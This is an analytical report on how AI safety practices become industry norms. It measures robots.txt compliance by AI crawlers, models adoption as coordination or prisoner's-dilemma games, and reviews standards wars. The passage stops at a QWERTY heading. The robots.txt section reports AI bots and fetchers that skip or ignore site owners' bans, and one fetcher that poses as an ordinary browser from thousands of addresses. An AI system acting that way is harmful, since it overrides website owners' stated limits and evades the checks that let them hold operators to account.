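# How AI safety practices become de facto industry standards

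## What makes a safety practice an industry standard

An industry standard is a way of making or doing something that the firms in an industry share. Some concern safety, such as a test before a product goes on sale, a warning label, or a rule about who may buy it. Governments write some safety standards into law. Many others start inside one company or a small group of companies and spread from there, with a law following later or not at all.

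AI has several practices of this kind, and this report uses two as its main examples of how they spread. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) ties dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record how someone made and edited a photograph, video or other media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, writes the specification.

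### The terms

In the broadest sense, a standard is a shared description of what a thing should be like or how people should do a job, exact enough that anyone can check a product or an action against it. For example, the standard for light bulb screw bases lets bulb makers and lamp makers who have never met use the same thread.

A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows and expects others to follow, though no authority requires it. For example, clothing shops in the United States commonly take back unworn goods within a few weeks, and customers count on it, but no federal law requires shops to refund someone who has changed their mind.

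A formal standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted under published consensus rules. For example, bank cards fit wallets and cash machines because their makers follow a size set by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The word "formal" refers to how the standard was adopted, and many formal standards have no legal force.

A consortium is a group of firms that writes or promotes a shared practice outside the formal standards bodies. For example, the Bluetooth Special Interest Group maintains the standard for wireless connections between devices such as phones and headphones.

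A dominant firm is one whose size or position makes others likely to follow its choices. Apple dropped the headphone socket from the iPhone in 2016, and most makers of expensive phones did the same within a few years, though they were free to keep it. A gatekeeper is a dominant firm that controls access to something others need and can refuse it to those who do not comply. Apple is also a gatekeeper, because developers cannot sell an app in the App Store unless it passes Apple's review.

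### Adoption, expectation and enforcement

People call a safety practice an "industry standard" when many firms follow it (adoption), when others expect firms to follow it (expectation), or when a firm that stops following it suffers consequences (enforcement). A practice can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

Most AI companies give their models version numbers, but this is only a widely adopted practice, because nobody would think a company that used names instead had broken a rule. Firms may all do the same thing because it is cheap, because they buy from the same supplier, or because their engineers trained at the same universities. When that reason no longer applies, firms drop the practice and nobody objects.

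People's reactions when a firm omits a practice show whether they expected it. Customers ask about the omission, journalists write about it, and the firm offers an explanation. The explanation is good evidence of a standard, because few firms would justify breaking a rule they didn't think existed. The standard is enforced when the firm loses customers, membership of a group, access to a platform, or a lawsuit as a result, and the state need not be involved.

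A safety practice becomes a norm when firms are expected to follow it and that expectation is enforced. Adoption alone is not enough. The number of adopters is the easiest figure to collect, but it is the least useful for predicting what firms will do once the practice starts to cost them money.

### Six measures of norm strength

Norm strength, meaning how far a norm binds, has six parts that someone outside the industry can look for.

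| Measure | What it asks | How an outsider can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the industry follows the practice? | List the firms that could follow it, then count those whose products or documents show that they do |
| Precision | Would two readers agree on whether a firm has complied? | Give both readers the text and the same case, and compare their answers |
| Stringency | How much does the practice require beyond what firms would do anyway? | Compare conduct before and after, and look for a launch, a sale or a feature that a firm gave up |
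| Verification | Can anyone outside the firm check? | Look for logs, audits or tests that the firm does not control |
| Cost of leaving | What does a firm lose by stopping? | Find a firm that stopped, and follow its customers, contracts and access |
| Durability | Does the practice survive once it becomes expensive? | Compare successive versions of the text, and conduct before and after a shock |

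Only coverage concerns adoption. Precision and stringency describe what others expect, verification and cost of leaving describe enforcement, and durability describes whether the adoption, expectations and enforcement last.

Some of these measures are harder to observe than the table suggests. Coverage depends heavily on which firms are counted, since nearly all of the five largest firms may follow a practice that very few of the next fifty do. Cost of leaving is hard to judge when no firm has ever left, because firms may be afraid to leave or may not yet have wanted to. Written penalties are then the next best evidence. A practice can also score high on one measure and low on another. For example, every firm in an industry may sign a vague pledge that requires little, so adding the six measures into a single score would be misleading.

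### robots.txt: a norm that crawlers follow by choice

The robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask bots to stay away from some or all of their pages, is a convenient test of these definitions because it has a long history and its workings are unusually easy to observe. It is, however, more a rule of conduct than a safety measure in the usual sense.

In 1993 and 1994, crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, swamped some servers with rapid requests. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, proposed a remedy, and on 30 June 1994 the members of a mailing list for crawler authors agreed on a version. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) records that agreement and states that the convention had no standards body behind it and was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, wrote that most working crawlers "either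 use it already, or have promised support soon". People who mostly knew one another thus adopted the convention and came to expect it of others at almost the same time, without any enforcement.

Search engines adopted the robots.txt convention, and it was a de facto standard for a quarter of a century. But developers came to interpret the rules somewhat differently, as Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which approves many of the internet's technical standards, made robots.txt a formal standard by publishing an exact version as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022). The text carries the consensus of the IETF community, but compliance is still voluntary. Its introduction asks crawlers to honour the rules and adds that they "are not a form of access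 authorization". The many requirements marked "MUST" bind only crawlers whose operators have decided to conform.

Before it collects pages, a crawler requests the robots.txt file from the top level of the site. It looks for the group of rules under its own name. If there isn't one, it uses the group under an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. It then skips the paths that the group disallows. This process depends on the crawler reading the file and giving its true name.

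#### Coverage

Adoption has to be measured separately for websites, which write the file, and crawlers, which read it. Adoption among websites looks high. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells scraping tools, found a valid file on 75.8% of 11,100 leading landing pages. But crawlers are the ones that have to follow the norm, and their compliance varies by type of crawler.

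Crawlers that gather training data or build search indexes have mostly complied with robots.txt. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers monitored the crawlers that visited their own websites. Seven, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's and Apple's crawlers, followed the file. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched it but crawled anyway. Smaller operators complied much less often. Of 23 third-party crawlers that worked for AI assistants, one read and followed the file and 20 never requested it.

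Fetchers, a newer kind of visitor, load a page when a chatbot user asks a question. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put questions to AI search services about pages on two websites they controlled and logged every request. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. The researchers saw no robots.txt requests from OpenAI's fetcher and none they could attribute to xAI's. Among ten consumer chat apps, one clearly requested the file first and five did not; the rest were unclear or fetched no page. A fetcher that never reads the file can follow it only by chance, but the test sites allowed every crawler, so the results show which fetchers read the file, not how often they violate bans.

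TollBit, which sells publishers tools for monitoring and charging bots, measures how often AI bots ignore robots.txt. Its *State of the AI Bots* put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure had reached 30% by the fourth quarter of 2025. PPC Land (2026) relayed a European figure for the first half of 2026, when about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that sites had disallowed. The lower figure doesn't indicate improvement, because it is a share of fetchers and the earlier figures are shares of requests.

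*The Agentic Web Index*, from Known Agents, another bot-control firm, reports much higher compliance, with bots following the rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. That figure covers all bots, and AI-related bots make up 28% of the bot traffic in the same data, but this difference in mix doesn't fully explain the gap. If the 1.5% of failures refers to visits, then even if AI bots caused all of them, only about 5% of AI visits would be violations, far below 30%. The two companies probably have different customers and may define violations differently. The safest reading is that coverage is high among the big training crawlers, low among fetchers, and medium overall.

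#### Precision

RFC 9309 is specific about its core subject. It defines which rule applies when two conflict (the longer match, or "allow" in a tie), how long a crawler may rely on a saved copy (normally 24 hours), and what to do when the file is missing. These details matter in practice. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first reported that 25.2% of the leading websites with a determinable policy blocked GPTBot, because it counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers. RFC 9309 allows crawlers to access any page on those sites, and the corrected figure was 16.8% of 6,368 sites.

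The robots.txt standard has two gaps. First, its rules can only allow or disallow a path, not state a price or a condition of use. *terms.txt* (2026) calls the file a preference signal that site owners are trying to use as a licensing system. Second, RFC 9309 defines crawlers as "automated clients" and doesn't mention fetches that a person sets off. OpenAI cites the user's initiative in its documentation as the reason robots.txt rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User. Anthropic makes no such exception for its own fetcher, so the two companies disagree about whether the standard covers user-initiated fetching, the fastest-growing use.

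The disagreement is also evidence that AI companies are expected to follow the rule. OpenAI gives a reason for exempting its fetcher instead of dismissing the rule as irrelevant. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a law paper, reports that most generative AI companies claim their bots respect the file, and firms seldom advertise compliance unless people expect it.

#### Stringency

Each website decides how much to restrict crawlers, and most restrict them little. In the corrected AnswerIndex count, 17.8% of sites blocked CCBot, which collects a public archive of the web that AI developers use, and only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. If a site doesn't block a crawler, the crawler only has to download one small file to comply.

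In 1994, a crawler barred by robots.txt lost little, because the closed areas were mostly duplicates, temporary files and endless automatically generated pages. Now they may hold the best text on the web. *terms.txt* reports that by April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains in the collections it discusses, up from almost nothing a year before. Scrapers also seem to comply less as robots.txt directives get stricter, according to earlier research that Chen and colleagues review. The directives are lenient on average but strict at the sites that AI companies would most like to read.

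#### Verification

Any site owner can check whether a crawler obeys robots.txt by comparing the file with the server's log of visits, without permission from the crawler's operator. Few safety practices are so easy to check, and robots.txt would deserve a high score for verification if every crawler identified itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers do, but xAI's presents itself as an ordinary browser, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues it used 7,774 different IP addresses across more than a thousand networks. The researchers could recognise it only because they had planted a unique tag in each web address they asked about, which an ordinary publisher cannot do. A medium score is about right, because the check is reliable only when operators identify their crawlers honestly.

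#### Cost of leaving

A crawler operator that ignores robots.txt faces little identifiable legal risk. *Putting GenAI on Notice* describes compliance as voluntary and says that ignoring the rules is not clearly illegal. Companies have also found it easy to depart from the rules openly. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed the language about robots.txt compliance for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on 9 December 2025. Perplexity takes the same position on its own fetcher, and in March 2026 Google documented that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file.

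A website that retaliates by blocking AI crawlers may hurt itself. When news sites used robots.txt to block them, their weekly traffic fell by about 7% within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton that PPC Land cites.

Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of more than 20% of web domains and can refuse a visitor outright, has begun to change this. It withdraws "verified" status from bots that abuse a site's stated preferences, which is a real penalty for misconduct, and calls the threat "a deterrent with teeth". Since 15 September 2026 it has also blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents by default from pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. The default block sorts bots by purpose regardless of their conduct, so it also applies to a fetcher that has always honoured robots.txt. For now, a company that stops honouring robots.txt loses little,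 though more than it would have a year ago.

#### Durability

The robots.txt format has lasted 32 years with modest changes, but the commitment to follow it has proved more fragile. When researchers in the 2024 study prompted ChatGPT's built-in assistant to visit a site, it requested the file and stayed away if the file barred it, though on one unprompted visit it did not request the file. By the autumn of 2026, its successor was not requesting the file at all in tests by Chen and colleagues. The formal standard was three years old when OpenAI changed its documentation, but it did not prevent the change because OpenAI only had to maintain that a fetcher acting for a user is not a crawler.

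## Network effects and why most safety practices lack them

The robots.txt format has lasted better than compliance with it. This is partly because website owners benefit from using a format that so many crawlers can already read, while crawler operators who comply gain little from others' compliance and could gain more by collecting the pages the others skip.

The website owner's gain is an example of a network effect, in which each adopter benefits from others adopting the same thing. A practice with strong network effects can spread through an industry and persist without enforcement. Most safety practices have weak network effects or none, so they need other support to spread and persist.

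### Direct and indirect network effects

A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have one. Economides (1996) shows in *The Economics of networks* that a network of *n* customers allows *n*(*n* − 1) different calls, counting each direction separately, so one more customer adds 2*n*. An eleventh customer on a ten-phone network makes 20 new calls possible, ten of which existing customers can make at no extra charge. Economists call this a direct network effect because the users deal with one another.

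An indirect network effect works through a second product. Someone who buys a personal computer may not care about the other owners, but more owners attract more software. Katz and Shapiro (1985) gave this example in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, along with that of foreign cars, which sold slowly at first because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*), where *r* is the product's basic worth to that buyer, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects, and *v* rises with *y* but flattens out. Buyers choose before they know how large each network will be, so the model keeps only outcomes in which their expectations prove correct. The same costs and tastes can produce several such outcomes. One firm can dominate, for example, because buyers expect it to and will therefore pay more for its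 product.

### Tipping

Tipping is the point after which each new adoption makes the next more attractive, until nearly everyone has adopted. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of this literature, describes a market of identical users, split evenly between two incompatible products, who want only to be with the majority. A small random shift puts one product ahead. Users who are free to switch then pick the leader, which widens its lead.

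The same feedback makes a network hard to start, since the first person to join gets almost nothing from it. According to Farrell and Klemperer, video recorders avoided this problem because people could record broadcasts before there were any films to rent. Machines that only played pre-recorded material failed, partly because they lacked that stand-alone use.

Economists disagree about how often markets tip. Farrell and Klemperer warn that researchers struggle to distinguish network effects from shared tastes or good quality. They also report that the economists Liebowitz and Margolis think software products mostly succeed because they are better.

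### Compatibility standards and quality standards

A compatibility standard is valuable because it lets products work together. A quality standard sets how good or safe a product or process must be, regardless of who else adopts it. An electric plug has to meet both kinds. The spacing of its pins is a matter of compatibility, since a plug that fits no socket is useless. The thickness of its insulation is a matter of quality, and it protects the customer just as well if every other maker uses less.

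Most safety practices are quality standards. They often benefit other firms, for example by preventing an accident that would have frightened everyone's customers, but this alone does not make a network effect. Under Farrell and Klemperer's definition, one firm's adoption must both benefit other adopters (the "total effect") and increase others' incentive to adopt (the "marginal effect"). In their example of a case with only the total effect, one firm in a small industry cuts its output. This benefits the other firms that have cut theirs, but they then usually want to produce more.

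### Ten firms and two games

Suppose ten identical firms are each deciding whether to adopt a safety practice. Adopting costs a firm 6 and brings it a private gain of 2, so a firm that adopts alone loses 4.

In game A, an adopter also gains 1 for each other adopter. In game B, each adopter gives 1 to every other firm, including those that stay out. If *k* other firms adopt, an adopter gets 2 − 6 + *k*, or *k* − 4, in both games. A firm that stays out gets 0 in game A and *k* in game B.

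| Other firms that adopt | Payoff from adopting (A and B) | Payoff from staying out in A | Payoff from staying out in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

#### Game A: coordination

In game A, no firm wants to adopt first. A firm breaks even by adopting if four others already have, and gains if five or more have. If all ten adopt, each gets 5 and none wants to leave. No adoption and full adoption are therefore both stable, and the industry tips toward full adoption once five firms have adopted. Economists call this a coordination game.

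The ten firms need only temporary help to adopt the practice. It might be enough for them to meet and agree to start on the same day, or to sign a contract that binds each firm only if the others sign. If the firms join one at a time and never look ahead, a sponsor could cover the losses of 4, 3, 2 and 1 that the first four face when they join, for a total of 10, and then stop paying. Heal and Kunreuther prove more generally that where choices reinforce one another and one stable outcome is better for everybody, a group can be tipped out of a worse one.

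#### Game B: the prisoner's dilemma

In game B, each firm also gets 5 if all ten adopt. But a firm that quits saves the cost of 6, loses the private gain of 2 and still gets 9 from the others' adoption, so its payoff rises from 5 to 9. The nine remaining adopters drop to 4 each, and the next to quit goes from 4 to 8. A firm gains 4 by quitting however many others still adopt, so firms keep quitting until none adopt and all get 0. This happens even though each adoption adds 5 to the industry's total (the adopter loses 4 and the nine others gain 1 each).

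Game B is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would prefer universal cooperation to none. The firms that quit are free riding, which means they benefit from others' safety efforts without contributing.

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) extended the dilemma from two players to many and looked for the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating while everyone else free rides. In game B, that coalition has six firms. Each member gets 1, and each of the four outsiders gets 6. The members need a way to bind themselves, because any one of them could get 5 by leaving.

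#### What repairs game B

Universal adoption can hold in game B if firms that don't adopt face a penalty of at least 4. At exactly 4, a firm does equally well by staying or leaving. Above 4, adopting is the better choice however many others adopt. If every firm complies, none incurs the penalty, but it has to stay in place because firms would gain by leaving without it. The penalty also has to be larger if violators can hide. If outsiders catch only half of them, it has to be at least 8.

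The adopters could instead keep the benefits to themselves. A firm that stayed out would then get 0, and game B would become game A. This could work for benefits such as shared warnings about attacks, which a group can restrict to its members, but not for the public's general trust in the industry.

Schelling opened with the example of ice hockey players, most of whom didn't wear helmets in 1969. One told *Newsweek*, "It's foolish not to wear a helmet. But I don't", because the others didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league required them. After a teammate's serious head injury, the Boston player Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet, but Schelling noted that local television viewers knew he didn't.

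### Which game AI practices resemble

Abbott and Snidal draw the same distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sorting international standards into prisoner's dilemmas and coordination problems. The table applies this distinction to five AI practices. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

| Practice | What a firm gains when others adopt | What it gets by staying out | Closer to |
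|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels, such as Content Credentials | More cameras, editing programs and websites can read and preserve its labels | Files with no label that others can check | A |
| A shared format for incident reports | More failures to compare with its own | Records that are hard to compare with anyone else's | A |
| Capability testing before release | Fewer accidents that discredit the industry | The same benefit, without the cost of testing | B |
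| Protection of model weights | Fewer stolen models in criminal hands | The same benefit, without the cost of security | B |
| Delayed release | More time for safety research to catch up | The same extra time, and customers who would otherwise have waited | B |

The top two rows describe shared formats, but the incentives for using a format can differ from the incentives for adopting it. An honest incident report embarrasses the firm that files it, while its lessons help everyone. A firm can also support a label format and still leave labels off images when the buyers don't want them.

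The bottom three rows are close to the situation that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when it calls responsible development a collective action problem. The paper's definition covers both games because it includes any situation in which each firm does best by defecting, given what it expects the others to do.

They also list five conditions that help firms cooperate, four of which correspond to payoffs in game B. Cooperation is more likely when the shared gain is large (5 each), when a firm that cooperates alone loses little (here it loses 4), when a firm that betrays the rest gains little (here 4), and when everyone suffers badly if all defect (here they only get 0). The fifth condition is trust, which is enough in game A because a firm that is sure the others will adopt wants to join them. It isn't enough in a single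 round of game B, because a firm that is certain the other nine will adopt still gains by quitting.

Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, since they also profit from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example's terms, drug companies already face a penalty of 4 or more.

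#### Protection of model weights

Firms have their own reason to protect their weights, because a stolen model is lost property. The private gain may exceed the cost up to a fairly high level of security, and a firm will pay for that much regardless of what its rivals do. Beyond that level, the protection mainly benefits the public, and the practice slightly resembles game A, because each firm's effort is worth more when the others make the same effort. If thieves can get an equally capable model from the least careful of ten firms, extra security at the other nine prevents little harm. But no firm will add this security unless it bears enough of the shared harm to care.

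#### Delayed release

Delay is the hardest of the five practices to classify. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

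Only racing is stable if the risk is low, only lasting joint restraint if it is high, and both in the middle range, as in game A. If one firm pulls ahead, its rival stops holding back and races to catch up, and the added risk threatens the leader's own profits. Secrecy weakens this deterrent, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

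Delay is therefore a coordination problem only if the firms can see one another's progress and believe they would suffer from the disaster themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second condition, since many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and firms may underinvest in preventing them.

If enough of the harm falls outside the industry, firms may not want the practice even collectively. Suppose each adoption in game B gave the other firms 0.4 instead of 1. Universal adoption would then leave every firm with −0.4, which is worse than if nobody adopted. Similarly, in each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each if both develop unsafely but only 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely earn 59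 each, while two who never do earn 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. Joint safety is therefore better for the players only if unsafe play carries a risk of disaster above about 13%.

Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These calls for restraint suggest that the companies see a joint gain in it, which a firm facing the −0.4 version would not. They don't show whether the companies are in game A or game B, because universal restraint is worth 5 to each firm in both, so a firm would call for it in either.

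### Whether safety creates its own network effects

The sorting may be too pessimistic about safety. Firms in one industry share a reputation, engineers may prefer to work for careful employers, and buyers come to expect whatever most sellers offer. If so, adoption by some firms might pressure the rest to follow, even when the practice doesn't technically depend on other firms using it.

Shared reputation is the weakest part of this case. When one firm prevents an accident, the public trusts the whole industry a little more, including the firms that did nothing. That is how game B works, though shared reputation does give firms a motive to police one another.

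Hiring and buyers' expectations are more promising, because they can penalise holdouts specifically, and more heavily as holdouts become rarer. Katz and Shapiro mention in a footnote that buyers may take a large market share as a sign of quality, and buyers may take a widespread practice the same way. Suppose that in game B a firm without the practice loses half a point in sales and recruits for each rival that has it. If nine rivals have adopted, the holdout loses 4.5 points and ends up with 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by adopting. The practice now has a network effect, and universal adoption is stable. The tipping point is high, since a firm only breaks even on joining once eight others have adopted.

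This works only if buyers and recruits can tell who has really adopted the practice. Suppose a firm can spend 1 on a published policy, skip the expensive tests behind it, and look the same from outside. Among nine sincere adopters, it would get 8 by pretending and 5 by adopting sincerely. The other firms have the same incentive to pretend. If all ten do, none benefits the others and each gets −1, which is worse than if the practice had never existed. Yet no firm would want to change, because it would get −4.5 if it dropped the pretence and −4 if it adopted sincerely. The network effect would then keep all ten firms claiming to follow a practice that none of them follows, and a count of adopters would show full coverage.

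How closely AI resembles this depends on what buyers can observe. Askell and colleagues argue that customers can't directly evaluate the safety of a complex model, just as they can't evaluate aviation software, and that waiting for failures is a poor method when a failure could be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence of how well these work over time. We would expect this if developers are rewarded mainly for visibly adopting measures, but also if the measures are effective and nobody has studied them for long.

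The case for the market is better where failures are small and frequent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Those businesses pay for the errors themselves, so they reward actual performance. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it doesn't capture the full value of its safety work. The paper's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where customers can't learn from a series of small failures.

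Hiring probably does somewhat more than sales to reward companies that do their safety tests well, since engineers can ask friends inside a company whether it takes its tests seriously. But those friends are also the people most likely to be bound by confidentiality, and a recruit who wants to work on the most capable model may overlook many shortcomings in a company's testing.

Schelling observed that enforcement usually depends on whether others can monitor individual choices or only their total. Anyone in the stands could see whether a hockey player was wearing a helmet, but a buyer can't tell whether an AI developer ran its tests properly unless the developer lets someone outside the company check.

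## What standards wars show about markets and committees

In game A, the ten firms had only one practice to consider. Often an industry has two or more candidates, and each firm would like its own to become the standard but would rather follow a rival's than have no standard. Economists have studied this mix of shared and opposed interests mainly in fights over product formats, such as video cassettes. They compare how well markets and committees bring firms to agreement when the firms want to agree.

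### Two firms that each prefer their own standard

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, model three ways two firms can settle on a standard. In the market, the firms act without negotiating. One makes a choice it can't take back, such as building a factory for its own format, and hopes the other follows. In a committee, the firms talk first and commit only once they agree. In the hybrid, they negotiate, but either can commit before they agree.

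#### One round in the market

In an invented example with two firms, a firm gets a payoff of 3 if its own standard wins and 2 if the other's wins. Both get 0 if they commit to different standards or if neither moves.

Each firm wants to commit while the other waits, but neither knows what the other will do. Suppose each expects the other to commit with probability 0.6. Committing is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Neither firm can do better by changing its plan, and 0.6 is the only shared probability where this holds.

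| Outcome | Chance | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One firm commits and the other follows | 48% | 3 and 2 |
| Both commit and clash | 36% | 0 and 0 |
| Neither moves | 16% | 0 and 0 |

The firms agree slightly less than half the time. Each firm's expected payoff is 1.2, which is less than the 2 that the loser gets when they agree. A bigger payoff for the winner makes agreement rarer. If the winner got 6 instead of 3, each firm would commit with probability 0.75, and they would agree 37.5% of the time.

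#### When a clash costs only a round of delay

In a committee, two firms that both insist on their own standard can meet again. Suppose they also meet again if both offer to give way, and that each extra meeting shrinks every payoff by a tenth.

Insisting is now much less risky, so the firms do it more often, each with a probability of about 0.84. Any given round has only a 27% chance of ending in agreement. The chance that they have agreed is 46% after two rounds, still just below the market's chance after one, and 61% after three. If they keep meeting, they are almost certain to agree eventually, and the average wait is between three and four rounds. Even after losses from delay, each firm can expect 1.96, compared with 1.2 in the market.

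Farrell and Saloner's general results follow the same pattern. In their model, the committee takes longer than the market but is more likely to produce agreement, and it performs better overall even after accounting for the value of speed.

They also find that the hybrid, in which a firm can walk out of the talks and commit to a standard, improves on the committee alone, even though walking out might seem likely to wreck the talks. This may be because a firm can end a deadlock by committing, since the other then does better by following. The risk is that both walk out at once. The more the firms care about agreeing, relative to whose standard wins, the more the hybrid resembles an ordinary committee.

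### Four paths to compatibility

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) adds two more routes to the comparison. A powerful player can impose a standard, or firms can keep their own designs and connect them.

| Path | How it works | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards war | Sponsors race for early adopters, hoping the market tips their way | Speed | Buyers lose what they spent on the losing technology |
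| Negotiation in a standards body | Members look for broad consensus before endorsing a design | Technical scrutiny and a better chance of a single standard | Long delays when members disagree |
| Imposition | A leading firm, a large customer or a government chooses | Speed, and an end to deadlocks | The chooser may be ill-informed or self-interested |
| Converters and multi-homing | Adapters translate between systems, or users join several | Nobody has to abandon a preferred system | Translation loses something, or a rival blocks it |

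There is little evidence on how often firms take each path. Farrell and Simcoe cite one count of about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop. Individual companies had produced 20% of them, consortia 44%, and accredited standards bodies 36%. Committees of some kind had therefore produced 80%, though economists have given more attention to standards wars and dominant firms.

The paths often combine. Makers of 56K modems ended a standards war by adopting a compromise protocol with elements of both designs. A company or small consortium can write a specification first and then submit it to a formal body, as Microsoft did with its Office document formats at ISO. The robots.txt convention also went from informal agreement to formal standard, but this took 28 years. Farrell and Simcoe report the criticism that moving a specification quickly through a formal body can bypass the balanced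 representation that distinguishes such a body from a consortium, and so give users false confidence in one company's technology.

An outsider can also break a committee's deadlock. In another model by Farrell and Simcoe, a neutral but poorly informed third party can impose a standard if the talks drag on. This often works better than waiting for the firms to agree or choosing blindly at the start. Some delay is useful because a firm with a better design has more reason to hold out, so its persistence is some evidence of quality. After a certain point, though, the added evidence doesn't justify more delay.

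### Four standards wars

Shapiro and Varian, two economists, define a standards war as a battle for market dominance between incompatible technologies. Their article *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999) draws on dozens of such battles over more than a century and identifies seven assets that help a firm win:

- control over an installed base, meaning the customers who already use its products
- intellectual property rights
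- the ability to innovate
- first-mover advantages
- manufacturing ability
- strength in complements, the products that make the main one useful
- brand name and reputation

None of the seven is the quality of the technology itself, though the ability to innovate comes close.

#### VHS and Betamax

Sony had a strong brand and began selling Betamax video recorders in 1975, about a year before JVC launched VHS. But the first Betamax cassettes recorded only one hour, too short for most films, while VHS cassettes recorded two. JVC also licensed VHS to many other manufacturers, so more factories made VHS recorders and more brands sold them.

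Complementary products, in this case films, then decided the outcome. Shops stocked more films in the format that more households could play, which gave new buyers another reason to choose it. *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988) describes the reverse, a "downward spiral" in which suppliers of complementary products abandon a format once people expect it to keep losing market share, and users then follow the suppliers.

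Betamax's one-year lead counted for little because most households had yet to buy a recorder when VHS arrived, and the market was about to grow many times over. Saloner thinks early agreement on one format would have been better, and reports that many observers believed the market chose the wrong one. Their complaint has some merit if picture quality was what mattered, but buyers who wanted to record a whole film had a good reason to choose VHS.

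#### Blu-ray and HD DVD

Two formats for high-definition films, Blu-ray and HD DVD, reached shops in 2006. Each camp had set up its own industry forum, and neither forum brought the two sides together. Farrell and Simcoe treat the rival forums as an escalation before the standards war, since firms can choose a body that already favours their design.

Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation 3 games console, which put the format in the homes of some people who might never have bought a separate disc player. Film studios then settled the contest. In January 2008 Warner Bros., which had released films in both formats, announced that it would drop HD DVD, and Toshiba, the format's main sponsor, gave it up the next month.

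In Shapiro and Varian's terms, Blu-ray won through its installed base and its strength in complements. The war also shows how the market and imposition paths can combine. Two years of sales had not settled the contest, but a few suppliers of something essential ended it in weeks.

#### TCP/IP and OSI

Computer networks need shared rules, called protocols, for exchanging data. In 1977, ISO formed a committee to write a complete set, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). A much smaller group of researchers, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was developing a rival pair of protocols, TCP/IP, which the internet now uses.

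Large computer companies, European governments and even the Defense Department backed OSI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013), by the historian Andrew Russell. In 1988, the US Department of Commerce decided to require OSI in all computers that government agencies bought after August 1990.

But the committee was slow. Each standard had to pass through four stages, and anyone with an interest could take part. Delegates argued over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". When computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic design choice, they included both options, which made OSI larger and more complicated. IBM's representatives skilfully steered the talks towards the company's interests.

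Meanwhile, TCP/IP worked and cost nothing to implement. Companies had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. By the mid-1990s TCP/IP was the de facto standard for computer networks worldwide.

TCP/IP rose with ARPA's help as well as through the market, so its success doesn't show that markets beat committees. ARPA helped pay for its inclusion in popular operating systems. As a large customer, the agency also imposed TCP/IP on its contractors. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so they had to switch to stay connected. Noel Chiappa (2013), writing on an internet history mailing list, called Russell's article fairly accurate but thought it put too much weight on the standards process. He called TCP/IP's head start in users "a Big Deal", because a bigger network is more useful to join.

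The government's purchasing rule formally required OSI, but that didn't keep OSI from failing. A mandated standard that isn't ready still has to compete with whatever people can already use.

#### The QWERTY keyboard

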